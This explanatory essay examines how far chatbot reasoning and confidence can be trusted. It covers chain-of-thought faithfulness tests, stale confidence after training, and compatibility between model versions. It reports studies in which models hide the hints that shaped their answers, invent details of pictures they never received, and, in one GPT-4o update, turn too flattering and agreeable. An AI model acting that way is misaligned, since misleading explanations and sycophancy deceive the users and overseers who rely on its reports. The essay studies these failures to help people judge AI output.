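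A strong agent may be able to turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one, so how far a question is from the training data doesn't determine whether a model can answer it. Users also can't easily tell which questions are unfamiliar, because developers of the leading models don't publish their training data.

Strong models can still make a mistake like the one in the letter puzzles. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested language models in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Claude Sonnet 5 did this until the researchers restated the rules as a menu, after which its bids were off by $8.70 on average. In 145 of its written plans, it had derived the best strategy for an auction in which winners pay their own bid.

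In that other auction, the standard advice for n bidders is to bid (n − 1)/n of the item's value. With four bidders and an item worth $40, that means bidding $30. The mathematics is correct, so a user who checked it line by line would approve the plan, even though it is for the wrong auction. GPT-5 made no such errors, so results from one current model don't necessarily apply to another.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers on both sides agree that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes one well-known set of failures to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics whose solution can't have been in its training data. Chains of thought can therefore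 work on problems that aren't close to familiar examples. This result doesn't show whether the written steps are a good guide to how the model got its answer.

### Stated confidence about newer facts

A model's training data end on a certain date, and some of its answers later go out of date. This is concept drift, because the right answer to a question such as "Who is the finance minister?" changes while the wording stays the same.

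Suppose a chatbot names the current holders of 100 public offices, with 90% confidence each time, and gets 90 right. A year and a half later, 20 of the offices have changed hands. If the changes are unrelated to its earlier errors, it now gets about 72 right. But the questions look the same, so a model that ignores the date will still report 90% confidence.

Someone who knows how often the holders of these offices change can correct the figure without checking any answers, by multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 to get 0.72. The same reduction would be too large for capital cities and far too small for share prices. A web search can supply the current names, but a chatbot that searches only when its confidence is low would answer these questions without searching.

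A related problem is whether a model's confidence falls when it has less evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) put 300 multiple-choice questions about videos to Gemini 2.0 Flash. With up to 18 frames from each video, the model's confidence was well calibrated. With only six frames, its median confidence was still 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

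Other figures from the same experiment are more reassuring. When Ortiz accepted only answers above a certain confidence, the model answered 63.7% of the questions with 18 frames and got about 9% of those answers wrong. With six frames and the same cut-off, it answered only 53.7%, again with about 9% wrong. So confidence did fall on some questions, enough for the cut-off to keep the error rate about the same, although the median did not show this. Also, a third of the questions were about things that a single frame can show, so six frames may have been plenty for those.

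*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. The models received questions about pictures without the pictures themselves, and many of their answers described what the missing picture supposedly showed. The researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and those of real pictures. Even correct answers came with invented visual details, so a user could not tell from the written reasoning that the model had received no picture.

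### Whether the steps show the real grounds

Researchers usually call the fidelity of a chain of thought "faithfulness". They most often test it by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, each model mentioned it in between 39.7% and 89.9% of cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so users can't assume that a larger model gives more faithful explanations. The exact rates depend on how the cases are classified, and three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

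What users can learn about an answer also depends on which text they see. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. The model mentioned the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in the visible answer in about a third, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw thinking text of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine, so users of those chatbots can't use it to check the answer.

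*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the model. For example, a remark in favour of answer B might prompt a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then decide its answer, so the explanation would be incomplete but not invented. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on it, so both the presence and the absence of a hint in the text can mislead.

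Researchers can also test the steps by removing or replacing them. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment on open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. In another experiment, replacing correct steps with irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task. A user who checks every step may therefore be checking text that barely affects the answer.

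Models also make reasoning errors without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which models had taken a clearly illogical shortcut without saying so. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a separate conversation to judge its own 13 confirmed cases, it called all of them illogical, and the researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But it also called 40 of its other 56 answers illogical, which the researchers counted as false alarms. The result is therefore weak evidence of awareness, because a model that calls most answers illogical would catch many real errors even if it could not recognise them.

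If reasoning were less faithful on harder questions, users would get the worst explanations where they most need good ones. The overall rates can't show whether this happens. Even if reasoning were equally faithful on easy and hard questions, users could see more unfaithful reasoning on the hard ones, because a model that is unsure of an answer is presumably easier to sway. Suppose a hint changes 5 out of 100 answers on easy questions and 30 out of 100 on hard ones, and the model mentions the hint in 60% of the changed answers in each group. The hint's influence would then go unmentioned in 2 of the easy answers and 12 of the hard ones.

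### When a better model makes new mistakes

The model may change even if the questions stay the same. Regular users learn from experience which answers they can accept and which they should check. Even an update that makes the model more accurate can make this knowledge wrong.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call this a problem of compatibility. A shorter version of their work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor goes on trusting its predictions for them.

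They define the compatibility of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}$$

Suppose the old model gets 80 out of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85, but the new one gets 10 cases wrong that the old one got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
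| Old model right | 70 | 10 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 |

Compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The new model is right in 85% of all cases, so its compatibility would be about 85% even if its mistakes had nothing to do with the old model's. It has therefore preserved hardly any more of the old model's successes than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would.

Some new errors matter more to a user than others. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with one particular user, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the model. Someone who checks all of a chatbot's arithmetic loses little if an update makes it worse. A developer with many users can't know all their habits, so the general score is more practical.

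### The experiment and the training penalty

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which people recruited online decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also choose to have the correct answer worked out, which earned them nothing.

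The game assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Halfway through, an update raised this to 85% for some players. In the compatible version, Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. In the incompatible version, it failed on some objects it used to get right.

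Compared with players who got no update, players with the compatible update did better. Players with the incompatible update did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate, because they had to relearn where it failed.

In the example of 100 cases, a player who knows exactly where the old model fails accepts its 80 right answers and earns $3.20. If the player keeps the same habits after the update, they accept 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones and earn only $1.20. A player who has fully learned the new pattern earns $3.40. Compared with earnings before the update, each case decided by the old habits loses 2 cents on average and each case after relearning gains 0.2 cents, so it takes ten cases after relearning to make up for one decided by the old habits.

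The result depends on the heavy penalty for mistakes and on a pattern of failure simple enough to learn. A chatbot's failures rarely follow a rule as simple as "blue squares", so its users probably have vaguer habits about when to trust it. Vaguer habits leave users less to unlearn after an update, but also protect them less from the chatbot's mistakes before it.

Ordinary retraining doesn't preserve compatibility by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital or unpaid loans, then trained replacements on 5,000. The new models ranked cases better, but their compatibility with the old ones was only 40% to 76%. The lowest score reflects the old model's weakness as much as the update. If the replacement was at least as accurate as the old model, the old one was right on at most 62.5% of cases, so its users had little reason to trust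 it. Updating a well-trained model would probably cause fewer new errors.

To preserve more of the old successes, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty during training:

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

L is the usual penalty for a poor prediction. D is the same penalty but applies only to cases the old model got right. With λ set to 1, a mistake on one of these cases carries twice the penalty of a mistake elsewhere. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible, but it also reduces accuracy, slightly at first and then more.

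They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities. This makes it more likely to copy the old model's mistakes too, unless the developer restricts the imitation to cases the old model got right.

An older version can also help keep a chatbot's stated confidence calibrated. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer science questions and found that it lost calibration late in training, as image classifiers have been seen to do. They saved a copy of the model from the early, better-calibrated stage and penalised the final model for moving too far from that copy's probabilities. Without such a measure, users who have learned how far to trust a chatbot's confidence may have to relearn this after fine-tuning.

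### Changes between versions of ChatGPT

The best-known comparison of chatbot versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

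Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither result showed that the model could tell primes from other numbers, so the test showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that are not prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less willing to work step by step when asked.

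The reply is right about ability, but the change still affected anyone who used the system. The March version got 97.6% of the original questions right and the June version only 2.4%, so compatibility on those questions can't have been higher than about 2.5%. A program built around the March version would have broken even if the newer model was better overall.

Users also notice changes in a chatbot's manner, which a compatibility score based on right and wrong answers would miss. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and too ready to agree. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. That August, OpenAI replaced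 GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users missed the older model's manner, and the company soon let paying customers choose it again.

An organisation that relies on a chatbot could save 100 typical questions with verified answers and put them to both the old and new versions before the provider withdraws the old one. The most useful result is the list of questions that only the old version answered correctly, because staff will go on trusting the chatbot on those questions. Total accuracy does not show which questions these are, and an increase from 80% to 85% might persuade staff to check answers less often.

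Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the organisation should also run the old version twice. If the second run repeats only 90% of the first run's right answers, a compatibility of 87.5% for the new version is only slightly worse than the variation users already experience.
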